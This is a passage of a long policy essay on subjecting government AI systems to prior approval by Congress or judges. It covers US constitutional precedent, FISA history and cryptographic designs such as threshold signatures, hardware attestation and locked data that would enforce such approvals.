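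The president would then submit a proposal that described the AI models and safeguards, reported the test results, and specified who could use the system and for what purposes. It would also specify which changes the agency could make later. After Congress and the administration negotiated over the proposal, both chambers would vote on an ordinary bill, which the president would have to sign unless Congress overrode a veto. The bill could include an expiry date, or cancel the approval automatically if the agency dropped a required safeguard.

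Officials who willfully used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would companies that willfully helped them. This would give a supplier like Anthropic a much better reason to refuse than its own terms of service, since it would be obeying a law instead of overruling the government. A presidential pardon could remove the criminal penalties but not the civil ones.

O'Keefe would rather have legislators vote on each AI system than write detailed rules in advance, because they cannot foresee every design choice and can more easily judge claims about a system that already exists. He also thinks government AI needs good "character" for situations the rules do not cover. Congress could hardly define character in a statute, but it judges nominees' past conduct and disposition in confirmation hearings, and he thinks it could do something similar for AI.

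Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress would approve an AI system and its permitted purposes but not its individual tasks, which officials would choose. Senate confirmation of nominees has the same limit, since the Senate votes on an attorney general once and does not approve each later prosecution.

### Could Congress do the job?

O'Keefe accepts that it is reasonable to worry about giving more work to an unpopular, gridlocked Congress, but replies that automating the executive without more oversight would be disastrous. He adds that early Congresses controlled spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, and that today's Congress still takes a close interest in major defence purchases.

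Gridlock would at least do less damage to liberty under his plan than under covert action law. To stop a covert action over a president's veto, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A majority in either chamber could stop an AI deployment by voting no, and the chamber's leaders could stop it by declining to hold a vote. But gridlock would delay useful systems too. Software that helped detectives find kidnapped children might sit unused for a year because the parties were fighting over something else.

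Party leaders would also be tempted to attach approvals for several AI systems to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Members would then have little chance to reject one bad system. Voting on each system separately would take longer, but the procedure would lose much of its purpose otherwise.

Congress once had its own source of technical expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), whose engineers could run their own tests and examine the methods behind other people's, so that Congress would not depend on executive bodies for this information. CAIRO's staff would answer to Congress, so the president could not dismiss them as he dismissed members of the privacy board. But a future majority could defund CAIRO, as an earlier one defunded the Office of Technology Assessment.

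**Secrecy.** CAIRO would also have security-cleared staff and secure computers for classified proposals. This would clearly improve on the Gang of Eight's briefings, because members could get technical advice before they decided. Most of the 535 members would still have to rely on colleagues who had seen the details. Secrecy is easier to handle when members vote on systems rather than operations, since a public bill can specify what a system may do without naming anyone it will be used on.

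Party loyalty is the most serious weakness. O'Keefe concedes that legislators have not checked presidents as the Constitution's framers imagined. He would give CAIRO separate majority and minority staffs, with more money for the majority but protections for the minority. A minority with its own engineers could expose a dangerous design, but a president's party that controlled both chambers could still approve the system.

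An approval would also outlast the people who gave it. Legislators might trust one president with a system and then see a successor inherit it. Repealing the approval would require the new president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Every approval should therefore expire about six months after a new president takes office, unless Congress renews it.

O'Keefe would let an agency make specified changes to an approved AI system, such as security fixes and better interfaces, but forbid it to adapt the system to riskier uses. Replacing the underlying model falls between the two, because a new model could behave quite differently even if the system's purpose and interface stayed the same. Developers release new models every few months, so agencies would be stuck with old ones if every replacement needed a new law. The approval could instead let a judge allow a replacement only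 if it passes the original tests. Congress could not give that decision to one of its own committees, because the Constitution forbids such "legislative vetoes".

The two exemptions need more work than O'Keefe's short article gives them. He would exempt narrow AI because it seems unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. But a simple program that only matched tax, travel and message records might count as narrow, and it could still produce the list of protest organizers. Under the testing exemption, an agency could call its first use of a new system a "test" and read the results. O'Keefe sees this second danger and thinks careful drafting can prevent it. The law could require agencies to test on old or invented data, and exempt a narrow system only if it cannot single out individuals.

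### The protest under each procedure

Suppose an American security agency wants its AI system to list the 40 or so organizers of Saturday's protest. The agency would not need a finding, because the covert action rules concern influence abroad and exclude work whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. If the agency wanted to secretly turn Americans against the protest, a finding could not authorize this, because the statute bans covert actions intended to influence US politics or public opinion.

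The agency might still have to tell the intelligence committees about the list as a "significant" intelligence activity. But the agency itself decides which activities to report, the Congressional Research Service explains, and generally has 14 days after that decision to notify the committees, by which time the protest would be over.

Under O'Keefe's plan, the agency would have needed a law months earlier if Congress had listed domestic intelligence as a protected use. Congress could have rejected the system, or approved it to investigate planned violence while forbidding officials to treat organizing a lawful protest as evidence of violence.

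On Friday an officer enters all 40 names, noting that 37 of them are often in contact with the three the informant implicated. The system is approved, its purpose is lawful, and nobody in Congress sees the request. Legislators might learn of it from a report the following year.

A judge would see it before the search began, and would probably allow the search of the three men and refuse the rest. But the judge could not decide whether the country should have such a system.

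| | Covert action finding | O'Keefe's procedure | A judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders consider | An operation abroad | An AI system and its permitted uses | A search of particular people |
| If they do nothing | The operation goes ahead | The system stays banned | The search does not start |
| Reasons they can give for objecting | Any | Any | Only those the legal test allows |
| Likely time needed | None, since it can start at once | Months or longer | Hours or days |
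| Main weakness | No power to refuse | No view of individual tasks | No say over whether to build the system |

Legislators should not take over the judge's role. A majority that voted on whose messages the government may read would be choosing among its own supporters and opponents, and the debate would warn the targets. Legislators are better placed to decide whether the government should have the system and what it must never do.

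The two approvals work well together. Congress could allow the system on the condition that it not reveal anyone's identity to an official without a court order. Congress would have voted months earlier, so only the judge would have to act between Friday's request and Saturday's protest.

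## Would the US Constitution allow it?

Suppose Congress barred federal agencies from using AI to identify protest organizers without a judge's order. A president who disliked the law could argue that approving government plans is not a judge's job, or that the decision belongs to the president and Congress cannot give it to a judge. If Congress had instead given one of its own committees a veto, the president could argue that the veto was unconstitutional, and would almost certainly win.

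Since no such law exists yet, both sides would have to argue from older cases about matters such as wiretaps, pensions and steel mills.

### Is there a case to decide?

Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has held that they can act only when they have a proper case or controversy before them (Siegel 2024). An ordinary case has two sides and a dispute that the judgment will settle. Federal courts may not advise the president on whether a plan is legal.

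This limit goes back to *Hayburn's Case* in 1792. Congress had asked judges to decide who was eligible for certain pensions, but the executive could reject their decisions, and most of the Supreme Court's justices doubted that judges could do such work. Margulies (2017), in *Searching for Federal Judicial Power*, thinks the justices were troubled more by the lack of a final decision than by the lack of an opposing party. Under an AI law, an agency could choose not to use an approval it had won, just as the police can leave a search warrant unused. But if the president could overrule a refusal, the judge would only be giving advice.

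The same question came up when Congress debated the FISA court in 1978. Laurence Silberman, a former acting attorney general, testified that judges could issue ordinary search warrants because these were "ancillary" to a criminal prosecution, where the defendant could answer the government. Intelligence surveillance often doesn't lead to a trial, and he warned that a judge who approved it would come close to issuing a prohibited advisory opinion. The Justice Department replied that there was "adversity in fact". Surveillance intrudes on the target's privacy whether or not she knows about it, so her interests conflict with the government's even if she isn't in court.

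Courts agreed with the department. In 2002, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review said in a footnote to *In re Sealed Case* that there was not "much left" to the argument Silberman had made against FISA in 1978. Silberman was one of the three judges deciding the case.

One-sided proceedings are also more common than the objection suggests. In *Article III Judicial Power*, Pfander finds them throughout the federal courts and notes that the Supreme Court has consistently upheld them. For example, judges used to grant citizenship to applicants whom nobody opposed.

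Section 702 is harder to defend as a kind of warrant, because the judge reviews rules instead of individual targets. Margulies compares this to reviewing an agency's regulations, which courts often do, but usually because somebody has sued. Former vice president Walter Mondale and his co-authors argued that the arrangement violates Article III, but a federal appeals court found in 2016 that it does not.

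Margulies defends it with a test from *Morrison v. Olson*, the 1988 decision that let judges appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials. The test is whether a new task fits the purpose and practice of courts. He would give Congress some leeway in fast-changing fields such as national security and new technology, which would help an AI law. But he worked out the details of the test himself, and the present Supreme Court, which has just widened the president's power to dismiss officials, may give Congress less leeway.

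### When the AI searches nothing

Suppose an American security agency already holds tax records, travel records and messages lawfully, and its AI system only combines them. The system doesn't enter a home or seize anything, but a court might still treat combining the records as a new search, since one appeals court has said that each search of stored messages must be reasonable on its own. The FISA court disagrees, and if combining records isn't a search, the comparison with warrants is much weaker.

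The Justice Department's argument from 1978 could partly fill the gap. The 40 or so protest organizers have an interest in the government not identifying them, even if it searches nobody. A judge could also decide a concrete question about each of them, such as whether the file contains evidence linking that person to violence.

This doesn't work for a forecast of which towns will see protests, because the forecast names nobody. A judge who approved one would be doing something close to giving advice. Approving an AI model before anyone has chosen a use for it raises the same problem. Those decisions are better left to Congress, which can act without a case.

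For taskings aimed at people, Congress could make the judge's work resemble a court case as closely as possible. The law should require the agency to identify or describe the people affected, and should have the judge decide whether the evidence meets a legal standard, not whether the operation is wise. A permanent advocate who argued against the government would also help. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* notes that people seeking a remedy in federal court typically must have suffered an injury themselves. An advocate might therefore be able to argue against a tasking but not appeal the judge's approval.

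It is also unclear how long the judge keeps control over the case. In an exchange on Lawfare, the law professors Stephen Vladeck and Orin Kerr disagreed about whether a surveillance case stays open until the order expires or ends when the judge issues the order. If it ends when the order is issued, a judge might have no power to step in when an agency changes its AI model a month later. Short approval periods would avoid much of this problem because the agency would soon have to apply again.

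### The debate over a drone court

In 2013, American politicians and lawyers debated whether a judge should approve the killing of suspected terrorists away from battlefields. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, were open to the idea. *A "Drone Court"* (Johnson, 2013), a speech by a former Pentagon general counsel, set out both sides.

Judges with lifetime appointments would bring independence and rigour to decisions the public distrusted. They would also set an example for other countries that acquired armed drones. If the law covered only American citizens, Johnson expected fewer than one application a year.

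Johnson's main practical objection was that the answers to most of the questions change too quickly for a judge. The government's criteria for killing a citizen required that the person be a senior al-Qaeda leader planning to kill Americans, that the threat be imminent, that capture not be feasible and that the operation follow the laws of war. Johnson had seen the assessment of whether capture was feasible change several times in one night. He feared that officials would reassess the facts less often if they had to return to a judge each time. He thought a court could plausibly rule only on the target's role in al-Qaeda.

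He also had constitutional objections. Judges who approve surveillance are extending their old practice of issuing search warrants, but they have no similar tradition of approving attacks on an enemy in war. And he thought Congress could not transfer part of the president's military command to another branch.

Johnson called himself a skeptic, and a broad drone court would largely have taken over the kind of job he had held. His practical objection is still convincing, and it applies even more to AI systems that select targets within seconds. His other objection, that judges would dislike deciding after hearing only one side even more if the decision were irreversible, is less persuasive. He is probably right about the judges, but irreversibility is also the best reason to ask someone independent first.

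He also warned that a special rule for known citizens could discourage officers from finding out who was at a target. AI could make it easier to avoid finding out, because a system can follow a phone or a face without attaching a name. An approval rule should therefore cover anyone the system singles out, even if officials don't know who they are.

### How far Congress can limit the president

During the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to keep them running through a labour dispute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The most influential opinion came from Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, who divided presidential actions into three groups:

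- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has said nothing, the action falls in a "zone of twilight" where the answer may depend on events.
- If Congress has forbidden the action, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the matter is beyond Congress's control.

A statute requiring a judge's order would put an unapproved list of protest organizers in the third group. The president would then have to show that Congress had no right to interfere, which is much harder than pointing out that it had said nothing.

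Jackson also distinguished between military power used abroad and at home. He would give the president the "widest latitude" to command the armed forces against the outside world, but not when the president turned them inward because of a lawful economic dispute. A lawful protest seems similar to such a dispute. But Jackson made an exception for rebellion, which would give a president a reason to call a protest a rebellion.

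The Supreme Court went further in the *Keith* case of 1972, holding by eight votes to none that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic security threats with no ties to a foreign power, as Turner (2017) notes. A president therefore can't avoid the warrant requirement by calling political opponents a security threat. The Court also suggested that Congress could set different standards for such cases and send sensitive ones to a special court. It expressed no opinion on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Because the case concerned wiretaps, it also doesn't settle what the government may do with records it already holds.

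*In re Sealed Case* contains a sentence that is more useful to presidents. The Court of Review noted that every court to have decided the issue had accepted the president's inherent power to search for foreign intelligence without a warrant. It then said it would "take for granted" that the power existed and that, if so, FISA could not encroach on it.

The court assumed, without deciding, that the president could ignore FISA. The appeal was about whether the FISA court could stop prosecutors from directing intelligence surveillance, and the answer did not depend on that assumption. The leading case it discussed concerned surveillance from before FISA existed, when no statute prevented the president from ordering it.

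Government lawyers still used the sentence. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration ran a surveillance programme outside FISA. Emptywheel's *In re Sealed Case and the Goldsmith Memo* (2011) quotes a Justice Department memo by Jack Goldsmith that cited the sentence when discussing the president's power. McCarthy, Rivkin and Casey (2006) argued that Congress would intrude on core presidential duties if it further regulated the president's intelligence gathering.

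The administration also claimed that Congress had permitted the surveillance when it authorized force against those behind the attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*, the administration read that resolution as overriding some existing prohibitions. If the claim was right, the programme moved from Jackson's third group to his first. An AI law should therefore state that a general authorization of force does not suspend the need for a judge's order.

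### A search the court could not approve

A judge's power to approve an action also depends on what the statute covers. The 1978 version of FISA covered electronic surveillance but not physical searches. In 1980, the Justice Department began asking the FISA court to approve some physical searches, and the court approved them without publishing any reasons. That October, the presiding judge submitted a memorandum in which the court's legal adviser concluded that the court had no authority to issue such orders.

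The next year the Reagan administration applied for another search order, but attached an argument that the court lacked jurisdiction. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue 2021) recounts that the court turned the application down. This was a victory for the government because it could now search on the president's authority alone, though the court did not rule on whether that authority existed.

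The gap lasted 13 years. During that time, the attorney general approved a warrantless search of the home of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer suspected of spying for Moscow. Ames pleaded guilty before a trial could test whether the search was legal, but the Clinton administration was worried enough to seek a change in the law. Congress brought physical searches under FISA in 1994.

An AI law could leave a similar gap. If it required approval only when a system "collects" messages, an agency could tell the judge that the court had no jurisdiction over analyzing messages it already held, and then go ahead. The law needs to define the covered uses broadly and ban them unless a judge approves them.

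### Why a committee cannot hold the veto

An immigration law let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation, but let either chamber of Congress cancel the suspension. The House did so in the case of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the House's vote was unconstitutional. The vote changed Chadha's legal rights, so the Court treated it as legislation, which must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto.

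For the same reason, an AI law could not let an intelligence committee approve or refuse each tasking. O'Keefe's procedure avoids this problem because Congress would act only through ordinary bills. Congress can also require an agency to notify a committee and wait 30 days, which gives members time to object or pass a law. *Chadha* does not prevent Congress from giving the decision to a judge, who would apply a law Congress had already passed.

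### Which AI uses could a judge approve?

The table lists the legal grounds for a judge's advance consent from strongest to weakest. The cases don't fully determine this order, and lawyers could reasonably rearrange the middle rows.

| Government use of AI | Support for a judge's consent | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Searching private messages or homes in the United States | The Fourth Amendment and *Keith* | Whether combining records the government already holds is a search |
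| Stopping someone's benefits | Congress controls the programme, and the recipient can oppose the government in court | Whether a judge could approve the system's general rules with no recipient present |
| Foreign-intelligence surveillance | Decades of practice under FISA | Whether the president could act without the court, especially abroad |
| Prosecuting someone | Judges already test the evidence for arrests and trials | Whether a judge could veto the choice of whom to charge |
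| Sending troops to a protest | Congress can restrict the army's domestic role | Whether a judge could rule before anyone has sued |
| Choosing targets in combat | Very little | Whether a judge could decide even a narrow question, such as whether an American has joined the enemy |

Benefits decisions rank high because they rarely require secrecy. If a law required a court order before an AI system's decision could stop a family's payments, the family could contest it in an ordinary two-sided case, although hearing thousands of these cases would be expensive. The judge's ruling would have to bind the agency, or the law would repeat the mistake of the law at issue in *Hayburn's Case*.

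For prosecutions, the danger is that a judge would start managing the prosecutors. In the orders reviewed in *In re Sealed Case*, the FISA court had required the Justice Department to invite lawyers from one of its offices to certain meetings between the FBI and prosecutors. The Department of Justice (2002) complained in its brief that the court was micromanaging the executive. The Court of Review agreed that the FISA court may well have exceeded its constitutional limits, because the attorney general decides how to use the department's staff, subject to the statutes that organize the department.

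That qualification leaves room for an AI law. A judge would have a weak constitutional basis for telling prosecutors, on her own initiative, which model to use or where to set its scoring threshold. She would have a stronger one if Congress had written those conditions into the statute and asked her only to check that they were met.

Congress has broad power over the use of troops at home, but judges have little experience approving it. The Posse Comitatus Act already limits the army's role in law enforcement, and Congress could probably also forbid the army to use AI to pick out protesters for arrest. It is less clear that Congress could require a judge to approve each deployment in advance, because that practice lacks the long tradition behind search warrants. Having a judge approve the search or arrest of a particular protester would be constitutionally safer.

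Congress has some power even over combat, because it decides which weapons to fund and makes rules for the armed forces. Jackson thought those rules might limit the president's command "to some unknown extent". A ban on a type of autonomous weapon would therefore be easier to defend than a requirement to ask a judge before each strike.

### Parliament's freer hand

British ministers could raise many of the same practical objections, but they could not ask a court to strike down an Act of Parliament. As Jackson observed, written constitutional limits do not bind Parliament. Parliament created the double lock by ordinary statute and could extend it to AI taskings the same way, without asking whether each approval was a "case". It could even let a judge approve troop deployments, although ministers and judges might both object.

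A later Parliament would be free to repeal the lock. A government with a majority in the Commons would probably succeed in repealing it, although the House of Lords could delay the change. If the repeal breached the European Convention on Human Rights, British judges could declare the new law incompatible with it, but they could not keep the lock in force.

Congress could repeal an American AI law too, and a president who wanted fewer restrictions would sign the bill. But repeal would not remove the warrant requirement in *Keith*, which comes from the Constitution. The government would still need a judge's approval to wiretap the protest's organizers as a domestic security threat, though perhaps not to have an AI system compile their names from records the government already held.

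## Can the AI system be built so that it will not run without approval?

A law that requires a judge's approval does not physically stop anyone from acting without it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) cites the case of a Brooklyn prosecutor who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to keep eavesdropping on a love interest. An AI system could be harder to misuse this way because its hardware can check for a genuine approval before the system runs.

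### From a text to a locked machine

The check relies on two tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file is a sentence or an AI model. Changing "three organizers" to "organizers" in a file would change the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same code.

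A digital signature shows who agreed to the text. The judge keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a related number, called the public key. Her computer combines the private key with the hash to make the signature. Only the private key can produce that signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that it matches that exact hash. A forger therefore can't move the signature to another document, as they could with a picture of an ink signature.

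Suppose the interior ministry wants to search the records of A, B and C, the three men its informant implicated. The procedure could work like this:

1. The ministry writes out the whole tasking, including whose records the system may search, for what purpose and from which dates. The text also contains the hash of the approved AI system, an expiry time and a number that no other tasking has used.
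2. A program computes the hash of this text, and the minister signs it.
3. The judge reads the text. Her own computer computes the hash again, so that she signs what she has read.
4. A secure chip in the ministry's computer checks both signatures, the expiry time and the single-use number.
5. If everything matches, the chip releases the key that decrypts the three men's records, and the system runs.
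6. The chip adds an entry to a log that nobody can edit, and sends a copy to the court.

Because the chip needs both signatures, the judge can stop a tasking but can't start one. The single-use number prevents the ministry from reusing this weekend's approval. The chip stops releasing data after the expiry time.

But the chip enforces whatever expiry date the approver signed, so it would not have stopped Section 702 surveillance when the statute lapsed, because the court's approval was still in force.

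### Three judges out of five

If a single judge holds the signing key, she might be ill when the ministry applies, or someone might steal the key. A threshold signature reduces both risks by dividing the key among several people. With a three-of-five threshold, any three of the five judges must sign together.

The mathematics resembles drawing a curve, where two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7. A program chooses the curve *y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*², whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret, and gives each judge one point on it. At *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the heights are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three judges can combine their points to find the secret. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two judges learn nothing about the secret, because a parabola with any height at *x* = 0 could pass through their two points.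 Real systems use enormous numbers. With a threshold signature, the judges' computers produce the signature without putting the whole key together.

The table assumes that each judge is available 90 percent of the time and that each key has a 5 percent chance of compromise.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that enough judges are available | Chance that enough keys are compromised |
|---|---|---|
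| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five judges is much better on both counts than relying on a single judge, who would be available 90 percent of the time and whose key would have a 5 percent chance of being compromised. But these figures assume that the judges' problems are independent. If there were a 1 percent chance of one event exposing every key, such as a flaw in a device all five judges use, the 0.12 percent risk would rise to about 1.1 percent. Political pressure can also affect everyone at once. A minister who blames the court for an attack could frighten all five judges, and judges appointed by the same person may share sympathies. The judges should therefore use different devices, work in different places and be appointed by different people.

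A rule that three judges must read every file would also triple the work. British commissioners would have an average of about 16 minutes for each request or review, down from 48. For routine taskings, one judge could decide, and two court officers could sign after confirming that the order is genuine. This protects against a stolen key but not against a poor decision, so a search of a protest organizer's messages should still need three judges. The court should also record who signed, because a threshold signature may not show which three people took part.

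### Kennedy's locks

The best-known machines that need outside permission are nuclear weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to allied forces. A memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), describes the available equipment. Some bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock and could be used only after someone entered a preset number. Bombs that were hard to refit would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

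Wiesner estimated that the programme Kennedy chose would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The armed forces took longer, and many smaller weapons still had no lock in 1974.

Wiesner's memo ranks four possible aims by technical difficulty. The easiest is to stop one deranged individual, followed by meeting the legal requirements for American control, and then preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis. The hardest is to keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that has seized it, which Wiesner thought would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if anyone tampered with it. A lock on government AI would have to meet something like the hardest aim from the start, because the executive already has the system.

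Wiesner also pointed out that officers at any level could hold the numbers that unlock a weapon. If the officer guarding the weapon held them, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without the lock. The unlock code at missile silos inside the United States was reportedly eight zeros for years, although the Air Force has disputed this. A statute on AI approvals should therefore specify who holds the approver's keys and forbid anyone in the executive branch from keeping a copy.

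Nuclear locks show that engineers can make a dangerous machine depend on a distant person's permission. But these locks help a president control the armed forces, and they are not a second lock on the president, because no judge or legislator needs to enter a code. Kennedy wanted the locks and could order the armed forces to install them. A president would have much less reason to make sure an AI lock worked if it was meant to restrain the president.

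### Orders that unlock records

A 2014 design by Joshua Kroll, Dan Boneh and Edward Felten, summarized in Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, comes closer to what a court would need. In one of their examples, a phone company holds the records, the NSA wants to read one, and the FISA court decides whether it may.

When the court issues an order, it publishes a sealed version that hides which record the order covers. The NSA cannot read the record without both a valid order and the published sealed version. The phone company doesn't need to learn which record the NSA opened, so its staff can't warn the target. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal the published version and prove which record the order covered.

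The team built one of the protocol's more advanced versions and found it "reasonably fast" for datasets covering a whole country. The protocol takes into account dishonest participants, including a court that issues an unjustified order, but it ensures only that such an order leaves evidence. In a comment on the summary, the software activist Richard Stallman objected that this would not protect a journalist's source. Once the state calls the source a criminal, he wrote, it has grounds for a genuine warrant.

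The same approach would suit the narrow order for Saturday's protest. If the ministry had to encrypt each person's records under a separate key, the order would unlock only the records of A, B and C. Those of the other 37 organizers would stay unreadable, whether an officer typed a name or chose it from a menu like the FBI's. But an AI system that looks for unknown suspects has to read many people's records first, so separate keys are much less useful for programmatic approvals.

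### Public proof about secret orders

Frankle and colleagues instead studied how the public could check that agencies had followed secret court orders. American law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data in 2016, many backed by such orders. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts often forgot to unseal orders when the secrecy period ended, and that neither Congress nor the public could tell how much surveillance there was. He proposed a public cover sheet for every order.

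In the cryptographic version, a judge who signs an order posts a "commitment" to a public log. The commitment is a hash of the order combined with a random number. It reveals nothing about the order but prevents the judge from substituting a different one later. The agency posts a commitment to its request, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which can show the public that the email address in the request matches the one in the order without revealing the address. The company then posts a similar proof about the data it handed over. If linking a request to one order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove only that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders.

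Each of these proofs took up 287 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second.

The system also produces national statistics without collecting the judges' figures in one place. Each judge splits her figure into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts, whose computers jointly calculate the total. In a simulation on one computer, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Harder calculations, such as counting the judges who had issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

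The design assumes that courts follow the protocol. If an agency or a company misreports what it did, the other can notice and tell a judge. But if they collude, they can leave the log empty. The only remaining check is then a trial judge who asks for the missing entries, and foreign intelligence seldom reaches a trial. A ministry that runs its own AI system on its own data doesn't need a company's help, so nobody outside would notice an unlogged search. The hardware should therefore log AI taskings automatically, and an outside body should control that hardware.

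Smith welcomed the system as a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea, according to MIT CSAIL (2018). The courts have been slow to adopt even simpler protections. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) reports that American criminal warrants still have no built-in protection against forgery. In 2023, Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker after receiving a fake search warrant.

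Court practices make it hard to add digital signatures to warrants. Clerks routinely add a case number or stamp after the judge has signed, which would change the document's hash and invalidate the signature. Some courts print, sign and scan their orders, and many federal districts now keep sealed documents on paper because they worry about computer security. Ukani and colleagues therefore concluded that a practical tool must show a company's reviewers which parts of a warrant may have changed. They built one that works with existing court practice, and it identified every attempted forgery in their tests.

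A chip that guards an AI system needs a definite yes or no, so a court would have to handle AI approvals digitally from start to finish and assign the case number before the judge signs. It would also have to put some of its most secret orders back on computers, which would need much better protection than ordinary court systems have.

### Which system is running?

A judge's approval means little if the ministry can replace the AI model afterwards. Hardware attestation lets an outsider check what software a computer has loaded. As the computer starts, a secure chip computes hashes of the software, which can include the AI model and its settings, and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. The court compares these hashes with the ones in the tasking. Manufacturers already sell processors with this feature, including some for AI.

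If an engineer lowered a scoring threshold from 90 to 80 after the judge had approved the system, attestation would detect the change, as long as the threshold is in one of the hashed files. But a harmless security fix would change the hash too, so the approver would need a quick way to sign routine updates. Otherwise the ministry would have to either run the system without the fix or stop using it until the approver signed.

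The court also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the computer. Attestation shows only that the ministry is running the system the judge approved, so if that system confuses people who have the same name, the ministry's copy will too.

### The text and the conduct

A signature proves that someone used the judge's key to approve a text, but not that the system followed it. If the order allows a search for "plans of violence", the system might report someone who planned to block a road, even though the signatures, the hash and the log entry were all correct.

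Zero-knowledge proofs would help only a little. They work well for a precise question, such as whether two email addresses match, but nobody has a formula for whether a message concerns violence. A large AI model also performs a vast number of calculations for each answer, so proving that it ran correctly would take far more computation than comparing two short documents.

The order should therefore state as many limits as possible in terms a machine can check. The chip can withhold a fourth person's records, messages older than a month, and any files beyond a set number. Auditors would still have to judge how the system interpreted "violence".

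Someone who controls the hardware, the model or a second copy may also be able to run the system without the judge's key, and a government may well control all three. For searches, locking the data makes more sense than locking the model, because the ministry could probably get another capable model more easily than another set of everyone's tax records. For a weapon or a power station, the lock should be on the controls. An independent body should have custody of the locking hardware, and inspectors should look for unlocked copies. The penalties O'Keefe proposes for using unapproved systems could also cover these copies.

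No technical measure can guarantee that a determined government will obey the court. But a good lock stops a minister from getting the list of organizers just by typing an instruction. The minister would probably need engineers, administrators or a supplier to knowingly help break the law. Any of them could refuse or tell the press, so the lock would bring back some of the human resistance that the AI system had removed.

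### Emergencies, lost keys and refusals

The three-of-five rule is less reliable at night. If each judge has a 50 percent chance of answering at 3 a.m., the chance of getting at least three signatures is 50 percent, while the chance of getting at least one is 97 percent. An emergency rule could let one judge's signature authorize one hour of use covering a few named people, and require three signatures for anything longer or broader. The chip could enforce those limits. If the law lets officials act before any judge answers, the chip could apply tighter limits and notify the court at once.

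Some machines can't depend on receiving approval from outside. The US Navy long relied on crew procedures instead of coded locks for its submarines' missiles, partly because communication with a submarine is unreliable. AI software that defends a hospital's network may also have to work when the network is down. Letting it take easily reversed actions without approval would be safer than giving the hospital a spare copy of the judges' keys.

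Keys will also become unavailable when judges lose them, retire or die. With all five keys in use, the ministry can get three signatures 99.1 percent of the time. With one key missing, this falls to 94.8 percent, and with two missing, to 72.9 percent. With three missing, nobody can approve anything. The court should replace a lost key within days and cancel the old one in case somebody finds it.

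A backup could restore the system after a disaster, but anyone who can use the backup can also approve taskings. The court could split the backup among several other courts and require most of them to agree before anyone uses it. Neither the ministry nor the company that built the lock should hold enough of the backup to use it alone.

Requiring signatures from three of the five judges prevents one or two obstinate judges from blocking every request. If three refuse, the ministry needs somewhere to appeal, as a British minister can appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The appeal judges should have their own threshold key, and the chip would accept their signature in place of the first court's. The ministry should also be able to appeal if the judges don't answer within a fixed time. The chip should never treat silence as approval, because a minister could then get approval by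 sending more requests than the judges can read.

If the appeal judges also refuse everything, the remedy has to be political. The legislature could change the legal test or exempt some taskings, but only by a public vote. Engineers will probably want to include a master key for this situation, but that would let the government run the system without the court's consent.
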